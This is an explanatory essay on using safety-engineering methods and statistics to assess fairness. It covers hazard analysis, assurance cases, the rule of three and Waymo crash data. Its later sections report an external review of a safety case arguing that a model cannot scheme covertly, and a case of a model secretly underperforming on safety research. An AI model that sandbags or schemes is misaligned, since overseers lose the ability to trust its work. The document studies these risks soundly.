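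Safety and fairness are likely to conflict when a safety measure judges people or their words and is wrong more often about one group. A stricter measure then prevents more harm in total but places more of the burden on that group. They are also likely to conflict when protection against attacks makes a model worse at the cases where it was already least accurate. Levelling down, which narrows the gap between groups by making results worse for the better-served group, becomes likely when a developer sets a target for that gap and chooses among the models that meet it by overall accuracy.

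Sometimes the conflict comes from limited resources and not from the model. Suppose the hospital's nurses already review as many flagged patients as they can. To flag 30 more people in group B, the hospital would have to stop flagging 30 in group A. If it dropped the least certain cases, about one in five would be urgent, so it would miss six more urgent patients in A to catch two more in B. The miss rates would be much closer, at 11.6% and 10%, but the total number of missed patients would rise from 42 to 46.

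Patients in group B would benefit from this change, so it differs from levelling down. Someone who cares only about the total would reject it, while someone who thinks group B has waited too long for equal treatment might accept it. Hiring another nurse would avoid the choice, and a model trained on more patients like those in B might too. Until the hospital has one or the other, its managers and inspectors have to decide whether the benefit to two patients in B justifies the loss to six in A.

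## Whether safety engineering can support claims of fairness

Before the hospital's managers can weigh missed patients in one group against missed patients in the other, someone has to notice that the groups differ and work out why. If the company then changes the model, the hospital has to convince its inspectors that the change worked. Safety engineers have methods for both jobs. They use hazard analysis to find how a system could cause harm, ideally before it does, and they write assurance cases to show why others should accept a claim about the system. They developed these methods for machinery such as aircraft and nuclear reactors, where the worst outcomes are physical, but some researchers now use them to look for unfairness.

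### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) begins by dividing a system into parts or steps. For each one, analysts list its failure modes, which are the ways it could go wrong, and note the effect, the cause and any check that might reveal the problem. They then give each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. A high severity score means that the effect is grave, and a high occurrence score means that the cause is likely. A high detection score means that the failure is *hard* to detect. Multiplying the scores gives a number for ranking the failures:

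risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Take the step in which the hospital's model flags urgent patients. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, sorted failure modes into four types that are useful here. The model could stop working altogether, work only partly by missing some urgent patients, do too much by flagging people who can wait, or do something unintended, such as favouring patients who have visited often. An analyst could write "misses some urgent patients" on one line and never think about group B, because FMEA does not require a separate line for each group. If the analyst does split the line, the scores might look like this:

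| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misses urgent patients in A | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 |
| The model misses urgent patients in B | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| The same failure in B, once the hospital reports each group's miss rate | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |

Group B gets a lower occurrence score because the model misses only 4 of its patients a month, compared with 38 in A. It gets a higher detection score because the hospital's monthly report gives only the overall miss rate, which hides the problem in B. B comes first on the list only because of this higher detection score.

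The last row shows a weakness in this ranking. Once the hospital reports each group separately, the gap is easy to see and B's number falls to half of A's, although the model still misses a fifth of B's urgent patients. The analyst could avoid this by basing the occurrence score on each urgent patient's chance of being missed, which is twice as high in B. The choice between counting misses and comparing rates also determined whether the hospital stayed within Varshney and Alemzadeh's limit of five to four, and FMEA does not specify which to use. Multiplying the scores can also mislead, because they are only rough ratings. A death that scores 10, 1 and 2 gets the same product as a short delay that scores 2, 5 and 2.

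### System Theoretic Process Analysis

System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, starts with what people could lose. Analysts ask who has a stake in the system and what those people value. At the hospital, one loss is death or lasting injury from delayed care, and another is worse care for one group without good reason. The analysts then look for hazards that could lead to these losses, such as an urgent patient waiting while nobody knows of the danger.

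Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. In table form, the hospital's might look like this:

| Controller | What it directs | Control actions | Information it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | The company | Set the miss rate in the contract, demand changes | The overall miss rate each month |
| The company's engineers | The model | Choose the training data and cutoff, retrain | Complaints from the hospital |
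| The model | The order in which nurses see patients | Flag a patient | The patient's records |
| Nurses | Each patient's care | Review a patient now or later | The flag and the patient's condition |

The analysts go through the control actions and ask when each would be unsafe. An action can cause a hazard if a controller fails to take it, takes it in the wrong circumstances, takes it too early or too late, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. For example:

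- The model does not flag an urgent patient in group B.
- A nurse moves an unflagged patient down the queue although the patient is getting worse.
- The managers ask the company to fix the gap only after renewing its contract.
- The managers order extra checks on unflagged patients in B, then stop after one good month.

The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might do something unsafe. The managers see an overall miss rate within the contract's limit, so they believe the model is working and ask for nothing. The company's engineers hear no complaints, so they don't collect more data on patients like those in B. The nurses have heard that the model is accurate, so they assume that a patient without a flag can wait. In these scenarios, nothing has broken and everyone has acted reasonably on the information they had.

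Each scenario suggests a requirement. The contract could set a maximum miss rate for every group, and the managers could get a report on each. Doctors could also examine a random sample of unflagged patients, since a hospital that follows up only the flagged ones may never learn whom the model missed. An analyst using FMEA might think of some of these measures, but someone who asks how each part could fail can easily overlook a problem that arises while every part works as specified.

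Roel Dobbe, who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" with Raji, makes the general case for this approach in "System Safety and Artificial Intelligence" (2022). Dobbe draws on Leveson's work to argue that no technical choice about a model can by itself make an AI system safe. Safety depends on how the model, its users and the institutions around them interact, so a hazard analysis has to cover all of them. Dobbe extends this reasoning to other values. Applied to fairness, it supports Selbst and colleagues' warning against testing only the model.

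The wider view has drawbacks. STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so the hospital would need another way to decide which requirements to meet first. The analysts would also find it hard to know where to stop, because they could go on to include the family doctors who refer patients, the insurers who pay and the officials who set staffing levels.

### What practitioners made of the methods

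It is easy to find a problem in an invented example that contains one. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) instead reports interviews with 30 people whose jobs at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer explained each method for about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the participant for ten minutes.

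The participants thought both methods would bring order to work that was often improvised. Some noticed that FMEA gives no guidance on the social setting, so analysts have to supply that knowledge themselves. Many liked that STPA starts with people and what they could lose, although one ethicist warned that a diagram of control loops replaces social realities with inadequate proxies. They saw their employers as the main obstacle. Employers reward product teams for launching products, and a product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

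These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering. Rismani and colleagues also cite a smaller study, in which Martelaro and colleagues interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. The 2022 paper's description of FMEA mistakenly reverses the detection scale, giving 10 to the failures that are easiest to spot. A team that followed it would give hidden problems, like the one in group B, lower priority.

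In the 2023 paper, Rismani and colleagues tried both methods on a tool that makes pictures from written descriptions. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had worked on such tools. They then analysed how developers prepare the training data, how they combine the image model with filters for unsuitable content, and how a film-maker might use the finished product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each analysis. Across the three stages, FMEA produced 47 failure modes and STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions, with some overlap.

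Many of these were fairness problems. For instance, a filter meant to remove text in other languages might also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool could be unable to draw what artists from those groups describe. Both methods found this risk, but only STPA found that the ethics team might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late, and that the product team never saw the results from the filter on finished pictures, a break in communication much like the one at the hospital.

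The trial is good evidence that people can use unadapted safety methods to find fairness problems. It is weaker evidence that these methods are better than the alternatives, because no other team spent the same time brainstorming without them. Rismani and colleagues compared their results with published research but did not check which of the predicted failures occur in practice. They also note that none of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and that experts with inside knowledge of the product might have done better.

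### A small assurance case for fairness

An assurance case is meant to show an inspector whether the hospital has dealt with its hazards, which a list of them cannot do. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and many other industries have since followed. Whoever writes a case starts with a main claim and divides it into more specific claims until evidence can support each one directly.

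Suppose the company retrains the hospital's model, which now misses two urgent patients a month in group B instead of four. The hospital wants to claim that it treats group B fairly, so it decides that the model must catch at least 90% of urgent patients in every group and that nurses must respond equally quickly to all of them.

| Part of the case | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The hospital's use of the model does not put urgent patients in B at an unjustified disadvantage | The claims below |
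| Context | Adults arriving at this hospital; the retrained model at its current cutoff; the hospital's two requirements for fairness | The contract and the hospital's policy |
| Claim about the model | It catches at least 90% of urgent patients in each group | 342 of 380 in A, 18 of 20 in B |
| Claim about the nurses | They see flagged patients equally quickly in both groups | Times in patients' records |
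| Claim about the standard | Patients and nurses had a real say in choosing it | Minutes of meetings |
| Claim about the future | The hospital will notice if the gap returns, and can act | Monthly reports by group; a contract term that lets it suspend the model |
| Objection that would defeat the case | Doctors never recognised some urgent patients in B, so the results leave them out | A review of unflagged patients, not yet done |

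The objection matters because the hospital counts a patient as urgent only if a doctor later records an urgent condition. Suppose doctors and the model both missed five more urgent patients in group B. The model would then have caught 18 of 25, or 72%, and the main claim would be false even though every document in the case was accurate. Safety engineers call an objection like this a defeater. The hospital could respond to it by asking independent doctors to examine a sample of unflagged patients from both groups. Until then, it should limit its claim to patients whose doctors recognised the emergency, and even for them, 20 patients is a small sample.

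A safety case for the same model would look similar and could reuse some of the evidence, such as the monthly reports. Its main claim might be that the model misses no more than 40 urgent patients a month. The retrained model misses exactly 40, so it satisfies that claim. It would still do so if half of those patients were in group B, even though it would then be missing every urgent patient in the group. The hospital can use the same method for safety and fairness claims, but it has to argue for each separately.

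### From safe to ethically acceptable

In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) proposed extending assurance cases from safety to goals such as fairness. Their example is also a hospital tool that sorts incoming patients by risk. They want a team to start the case before building anything, by deciding which ethical goals matter, taking steps to meet them and keeping evidence of those steps. "This tool is fair" would be too vague as a main claim, so the team has to name the system, the setting and the kind of fairness it means, because people may reasonably want different things in different settings.

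Burr and Leslie also ask the team to state the *warrant*, the reason why a piece of evidence supports a claim. The idea comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. If you hear a knock at the door, you can conclude that it is probably your friend only if you were expecting them. The hospital's evidence about group B supports its claim only if doctors recognise urgent illness as reliably in B as in A. This warrant is easy to leave out, and the defeater gives a reason to doubt it. A team that had to write it down would be more likely to notice that nobody had checked it.

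An organisation could use a polished assurance case to make a bad project look respectable. Burr and Leslie acknowledge this risk, but reply that people can find the gaps in an argument more easily when they can see its structure. That is true only if outsiders can read the case and have time to examine it. Because writing a full case takes work, Burr and Leslie suggest that low-risk projects use the method to guide discussion without producing one.

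In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) apply the method to a real project, a system that predicts whether people with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. They object to the common practice of testing fairness once, shortly before or after launch, with a single statistic. Instead, they list points to consider at twelve stages, from planning the project to withdrawing the system.

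The developers of the diabetes system selected 42,000 of 476,000 patient records and used the 20 most common measurements. They replaced missing measurements with averages from other patients. In a fairness case, they would have to justify each of these choices. If one group had fewer tests, for example, the averages could make the sickest patients in that group look healthier than they were. A check at launch might reveal the gap in accuracy, but the team would then have to work backwards to find the cause.

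Kaas and colleagues also consider fairness to clinicians, which statistics about patients leave out. A doctor might be blamed for following a wrong prediction or for overruling a right one. Nurses might have to watch for errors in the system without extra time. In the hospital example, this would mean asking who is accountable for a missed patient when a nurse has relied on the model as instructed. However, the example only illustrates the method and is far from a finished case. The performance measures that Kaas and colleagues describe cover all patients together, so they could not support a claim about any particular group.

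*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a template for arguing a broader claim, that the use of a system is ethically acceptable, which it defines as use that nobody affected could reasonably reject. A team using the template first lists the benefits to each group of people, the risks that remain after it has done what it can to reduce them, and any limits on people's control over their own lives. It then considers how these are distributed. No group should bear only risks, and a group that bears risks for very little benefit should be compensated. The team also checks whether the system would entrench existing inequalities. Finally, it discusses the distribution with the people affected and adjusts the plan until everyone can accept it.

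A system that reduces total harm can still fail the rule that no group may bear only risks. Suppose nurses missed 15% of urgent patients in each group before the hospital bought its model.

| | Missed by nurses alone | Missed with the original model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 57 | 38 | 19 fewer |
| Group B | 3 | 4 | 1 more |
| All | 60 | 42 | 18 fewer |

A safety case based on the total would strongly favour the original model. But that model leaves patients in group B slightly worse off, so under Porter and colleagues' template the hospital could not use it unchanged unless those patients benefited in some other way. The retrained model, which misses two patients in B, would pass this part of the test. The result depends heavily on how many patients nurses miss without the model. If nurses alone had missed five patients in B, the original model would have benefited that group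 too, and the hospital could have passed while still missing twice the share of patients in B as in A. The team would then have to consider that gap when it looked at inequality.

Porter and colleagues note that people usually regard discrimination as an injustice, and that it does not always cause harm. They still put it in the part of the template that deals with harm, because it may cause harm and engineers can manage it there. They return to fairness when they consider the distribution. A hospital could therefore use the template without settling whether discrimination is a harm or an injustice. It would still have to decide how much discriminatory bias is tolerable, which Porter and colleagues leave open.

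All three proposals are promising, but none includes a test of whether teams that write such cases build fairer systems than teams that do not. They are also less independent than they may seem, since Burr and Habli each co-wrote two of them.

### Who decides what counts as a loss

A hazard analysis can show how a loss might come about only after someone has named that loss. STPA helped find fairness problems in the image-generation tool partly because Rismani and colleagues had listed "loss of diversity" as a loss. They listed it because artists and developers had said they valued diversity. If the hospital listed only deaths, injuries and costs, its analysts could follow every step correctly and still concentrate on the 38 patients missed in group A.

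In the 2022 interviews, participants wanted guidance on how far to protect the company, its users or society. A product manager said that the people with the right knowledge are usually not on the team, and that finding and briefing them takes time. People may also dispute the system's purpose, as in Rismani and colleagues' example of software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make that software slightly safer, but neither would answer the objection that nobody should automate that judgement.

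People who write safety cases for the most advanced AI models face the same question. Feakins and colleagues point out that one influential approach covers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that flatters its users could reinforce their prejudices without coming near that threshold. Feakins and colleagues also ask whether giving a model the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches billions, and who decides. Traditional safety engineering gives only limited help because it has mostly dealt with physical and environmental harm, and has only recently begun to include psychological and social harm.

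The usual answer is to involve the people affected, which would probably improve the hospital's list. Patients in group B might mention losses that no engineer would think of, such as having to argue with staff before anyone takes their pain seriously. But if the hospital writes the final list, it can still leave these losses out. A regulator could prevent that by requiring the list to include some losses, as the European Union's AI Act does with breaches of fundamental rights.

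### Whether authors look for reasons they might be wrong

The hospital would be writing a case for a model it has already bought and wants to use, so its staff would look for evidence that the model is fair and might stop when they had enough to fill the document. Safety engineers know this danger well. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely confirm a decision. Their criticism deserves attention because they support safety cases and want AI companies to write better ones.

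Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate too much on tests shortly before release. Such tests can at best show that the developer found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the final tests are only part of the argument for its safety. A fairness case that the hospital started after the purchase would have the same weakness, because it could report miss rates but not influence how the company collected its data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks developers should concentrate on gathering evidence because writing safety cases has bad effects on their thinking. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case should itself be a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout a project.

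One remedy is to have outsiders examine the argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people reviewed a safety case that Google DeepMind had published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. It argued that a model would need both an exceptional ability to hide its actions and an understanding of its own situation to do this, and tests suggested that Gemini did not have both.

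The reviewers praised the argument's clarity but could not tell exactly what it was meant to prove, because the company had not defined "severe harm". In other work, the company had said that the definition was for society to decide. The reviewers thought a developer must at least state what scale of harm its case covers. They had to supply their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. A fairness case that did not define "unjustified disadvantage" would have the same problem, since the developer could later say that any gap an outsider found was too small to count.

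Two of the reviewers then went through the argument step by step, one on each branch, and listed everything that could defeat it. The need for exceptional stealth rested on the premise that employees under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. The company described its support for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human workers. They offered counterexamples in which nobody had needed to hide anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so it is a weaker counterexample than the CrowdStrike outage, which they say cost at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone.

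Even perfect tests of the model would not have removed this weakness, because it was in the reasoning about why the tests mattered. The importance of the hospital's results likewise depends on its assumption about its doctors. More months of results would make the figure of 18 out of 20 more precise but would not reveal urgent patients whom nobody had recognised as urgent. Someone has to question the assumption, and a patient whom the hospital once sent home too early may do so sooner than the manager who chose the model.

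Outside review also has limits. The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and did not know, for example, which employees would use the model or what tools it could operate. They tried a formal method of weighing the evidence, which made them think harder but gave results that were not directly useful. The review took one person about four months of full-time work, and it was possible only because the company had published its case. Few patients' groups could pay for such a review of every model a hospital buys. A regulator could reserve full reviews for the systems that can do the most damage, and publish the defeaters that reviewers find so that other hospitals can check whether they apply to their own cases.

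## How much testing justifies confidence

In its fairness case, the hospital reported that the retrained model caught 18 of 20 urgent patients in group B. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. If the original model catches 80% of such patients in the long run, it would by chance catch at least 18 of 20 in about one month in five.

A model's failure rate is hard to estimate when the group is small or the failure is rare, because there are few failures to count. A rate calculated from four failures is very uncertain, whether they happened among 20 patients or over 20 million miles of driving.

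### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Suppose the hospital worries about a graver error, in which the model attaches one patient's score to another patient's record. It has never seen this happen. If the chance of the error is p for each patient, and what happens to one patient does not affect the next, the chance of n patients in a row without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

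(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reading about operations with no complications, provided the series included more than 30 patients.

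To show that the error happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, the hospital needs about 3,000 cases without the error in each group. Collecting these cases takes much longer if the error can affect only urgent patients.

| Who could suffer the error | Clean cases needed | Time for group A | Time for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any patient | 3,000 | 10 days | 6 months |
| Urgent patients only | 3,000 | 8 months | 12.5 years |

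A single error among group B's patients would raise the number needed from 3,000 to about 4,700, or more than nine months of patients.

The rule is easy to misuse when comparing groups. After one month without the error in either group, the upper bound is about 0.3 errors per 1,000 patients in A and 6 per 1,000 in B. B's bound is 19 times as high because the hospital has less data on B. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also warns against combining such bounds. If the hospital added up separate bounds for ten possible errors, the total would be far too pessimistic.

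### Comparing the two miss rates

The original model missed 38 of 380 urgent patients in A and 4 of 20 in B, so B's miss rate was twice A's. The usual way to find the uncertainty in such a ratio is to work with its logarithm, which has a standard error of:

√(1/4 − 1/20 + 1/38 − 1/380) ≈ 0.47

Multiplying this by 1.96 and reversing the logarithm gives a factor of about 2.5. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by that factor gives a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 5. The month's results are therefore consistent with the model missing B's patients anywhere from slightly less often than A's to five times as often.

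Almost all of this uncertainty comes from group B. Even if the hospital knew A's miss rate perfectly, the interval would still run from about 0.8 to 4.8. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, makes the same point on its safety website with the example of a class of 20 students. If ten of them fail an exam that 30% of the district's students fail, the difference could be due to chance, and comparing the class with the whole state instead of the district would hardly change the uncertainty.

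More months of data on B do help. If the miss rates stayed the same, the interval would narrow like this:

| Months | Missed in A | Missed in B | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 of 380 | 4 of 20 | 0.8 to 5.1 |
| 2 | 76 of 760 | 8 of 40 | 1.04 to 3.9 |
| 4 | 152 of 1,520 | 16 of 80 | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| 12 | 456 of 4,560 | 48 of 240 | 1.5 to 2.6 |

Two months of data would be just enough to exclude a ratio of 1, but real results vary from month to month. If the model really misses B's patients twice as often, one month of data has only about a one-in-three chance of establishing a gap, and four months have roughly a four-in-five chance.

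### Why "no significant difference" is not evidence of fairness

After the first month, the company could truthfully tell the inspectors that it had found no statistically significant difference between the groups. But its test would probably not have detected a real doubling of the miss rate. The fewer people a developer tests from a small group, the easier it is to pass such a test, so the developer has an incentive to collect little data.

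Inspectors can prevent this by making the hospital prove that any gap is small. They might require the whole interval to lie below Varshney and Alemzadeh's limit of 5/4. Meeting that requirement would take about three years, even if the model missed exactly 10% of urgent patients in both groups. Ruling out a doubling would take about four months, so the inspectors might require that first.

The burden of proof also determines which patients bear the uncertainty. If the hospital can keep using the model until someone proves a gap, group B's patients bear the risk that one exists. If the hospital must first prove that there is no large gap, patients in both groups may wait years for a model that would have helped them. The hospital can take simple precautions without either proof. Four misses among 20 patients justify having a doctor recheck unflagged patients in group B, since little is lost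 if the gap turns out to be chance.

Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. Suppose the hospital compares 20 subgroups defined by age, sex, race and language, and the model in fact treats them all equally well. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

One remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, so that each has only a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. But the hospital would then need about 2.4 times as much data to establish the same gap, which would take longest to collect for the smallest groups. It may do better to choose a few comparisons in advance and treat a surprising gap in any other subgroup as a reason to collect new data on that subgroup.

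### How many miles a driverless car needs

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Google's self-driving cars, the predecessors of Waymo's, had covered about 1.3 million miles by the time of the study.

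| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The test in the last row also has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars were safe by test driving alone before selling them.

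Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the lowest mileage Kalra and Paddock gave for testing the risk of deaths. This does not settle their question, because that mileage is enough only if there are no deaths, and Waymo counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to test for fatal crashes separately.

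The evidence for the combined category is strong. Waymo reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. If the estimate for human drivers is accurate, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles was for cars only 20% safer than people, but a much bigger improvement takes far fewer miles to establish.

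The results for single cities are less certain. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none in any of them. The rule of three separates the three records:

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound per million miles | Human drivers' rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
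| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars are clearly safer than human drivers by this measure, and in Austin they only just pass. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes on average over the same distance as Waymo's cars, with about a 15% chance of having none.

An outside study supports the overall result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. They read the official crash reports and counted only incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such incidents in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers'. The researchers caution that being safer than human drivers, some of whom are drunk or distracted, does not make a car "safe".

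The study found that Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than human drivers' in Austin and 19% higher for crashes involving cyclists. But the Austin figure rests on two crashes and the cyclist figure on three, and the interval for cyclists runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. The study gives intervals for 17 subgroups by type of crash, number of vehicles and severity. Nine of these intervals exclude an equal rate, all in Waymo's favour, whereas chance alone would produce about one. In Waymo's later figures, which count only crashes with injuries, its cars had nine crashes involving cyclists, where human drivers would have had about 65.

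Even 271 million miles of driving are too few to show whether Waymo's driverless cars hit children more often than adults. This would be useful to know, because tests of pedestrian detectors found that they missed children more often. Waymo's website compares crashes by city, severity and type, but doesn't separate children from adults. Its cars had only seven injury crashes with pedestrians over that distance, and although such a low number is excellent for pedestrians, it is far too small to compare two age groups.

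### When old evidence stops applying

The formulas assume that the cases are independent, that the system stays the same and that future cases resemble past ones. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice.

Suppose the 3,000 clean cases in group B came from 1,000 people who each visited three times, and the model always treats the same person the same way. The hospital then has only 1,000 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 1 to 3 errors per 1,000. Errors by driverless cars are related for a different reason, which is that the cars share software and can all make the same mistake in the same conditions. Millions of miles driven in dry conditions provide very little evidence about how the cars handle floods. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo suspended its Atlanta service after its cars had trouble with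 floods.

Updates make it harder to collect enough evidence on a small group. If the company retrained the hospital's model every three months, each version would be used on about 1,500 patients in group B. Even if a version made no errors on them, the company could not show that its error rate in that group was below 2 per 1,000. In group A, each version would be used on 28,500 patients, and a perfect record could show that the error rate was below about 0.1 per 1,000.

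Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software releases. It says that splitting them would leave too little data on each release, that studies of other car safety technology also combine versions, and that it checks every release separately before use. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole programme, but it could hide a bad update. Waymo's cars have about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If the latest release had three times that rate and had driven 10 million of the 271 million miles, the combined rate would rise only to about 0.72.

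Distribution shift, in which a system encounters new people or conditions, can make old evidence misleading even if the system never changes. Waymo's data come from cities with no appreciable snow, and its comparisons leave out freeways. In July 2026, Waymo was preparing to carry employees without a human driver in Denver, where it snows. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has not yet operated.

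Lopez-Paz and colleagues argue that many well-known cases of unfairness are failures of this kind. One of their examples is a Nikon camera that warned Asian people with open eyes that they had blinked. In their view, passing a fairness test on one population gives no evidence about whether a system would pass on another.

That may be too strong when the populations are similar, and some measures carry over better than others. Suppose a second hospital, where half the patients are in group B, buys the original model. If the miss rate within each group stayed the same, the hospital's overall miss rate would be 15%, not the seller's average of 10.5%. The hospital could have predicted this from separate miss rates for A and B, but that prediction would also be wrong if patients in B tended to arrive there at a later stage of illness.

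A 95% interval doesn't account for changes to the system or its setting. It measures only the chance variation in which cases occurred, so more cases from the old setting would make it narrower without making it more relevant. Varshney and Alemzadeh call the remaining doubt epistemic uncertainty. Strictly, the count of clean cases returns to zero after an update or a move. A developer who wants to keep some of the old evidence has to argue in the assurance case that the change does not matter, and reassessing an assurance case takes time. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, estimate that putting numbers on confidence in a typical case takes 13 to 26 hours.

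### Ways to need less testing

Hospitals can pool their data. Six hospitals like this one, using the same version of the model, would together see 3,000 patients in group B in one month instead of six. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information when an event has not yet happened, including what people knew before the test. If the hospital judged that earlier evidence was worth 2,000 clean cases, it would need only 1,000 more from group B, which would take two months. However, if that evidence came from group A, the hospital would be assuming that the model works equally well for both groups, which is what the test is meant to check. Data on similar patients elsewhere would be a better source.

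Stress tests provide rare cases on demand. A patients' group could collect the records of 1,000 urgent patients in B from several hospitals' archives and run the model on them in a day, whereas this hospital would take more than four years to see as many. Waymo used a similar approach for fatal crashes. It reconstructed real ones from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulation, and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which Waymo cannot yet get from its road miles. But the simulation contained only crashes that people had caused, so it could not reveal kinds that only a computer would cause. A hospital also cannot use a stress test to estimate how often failures will happen in use, because someone chose the cases. The results mean little if the developer has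 already trained the model on those cases.

Monitoring a system in use provides evidence about the current version in its real setting. The hospital would have to decide in advance what result would make it act. If it tested for a gap every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if there were no gap. Monitoring also requires the right records. The US government makes companies report driverless cars' crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that companies other than Waymo don't volunteer their mileage. Without it, nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

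The main drawback of monitoring is that it reveals failures only after people have suffered them. Releasing a system in stages limits how many people are affected. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and regulations that can change as evidence comes in. Waymo starts in a new city by carrying only its own employees, and is testing a new type of vehicle with a specialist on board. These measures protect passengers more than pedestrians, who share the road with the cars from the first day. A hospital can start more safely by running the model for some months without showing nurses the flags, and comparing its output with what doctors find.

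The rule of three can help decide how large the next stage should be. After n clean cases, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/n, so the next n cases should include no more than about three errors on average. But the hospital has to calculate this bound separately for each group. Suppose that after a clean month with 10,000 patients, the company offers the model to the second hospital, which also has 10,000 patients a month, half of them in group B. Counting everyone together, the company could expect at most three errors in the first month. But only 500 of the clean cases were from group B, so the bound for the next 5,000 patients in that group is 30 errors. To keep that bound at three, the company would have to limit the next stage to 500 patients from group B.

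## Evidence when discrimination or failure may be intended

Three thousand cases without an error can show that the error is rare only if nobody selected them for being error-free. The usual calculations assume that failures occur by chance and that testers want to find them. The National Science and Technology Council listed intentional and unintended failures together, but someone who intends a failure may also try to control the evidence about it.

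Suppose 100 companies sell models like the hospital's, and half of the models work equally well for every group. An equal model always passes a fairness test, and an unequal one has a one-in-five chance of passing by luck. If every seller is honest, 50 equal and 10 unequal models pass, so a buyer can be about 83% confident in a model that passed. Now suppose 20 of the 50 sellers with unequal models make sure that theirs pass. Of the other 30, six pass by luck:

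50 / (50 + 20 + 6) ≈ 66%

A huge test would eliminate lucky passes, but it would raise confidence only to 71%, compared with 100% if sellers were honest. The remaining doubt is about who controls the test, so more data of the same kind cannot remove it. The party under test may now include the model itself, since OpenAI reported in "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks" (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

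### Masking, misuse and neglect

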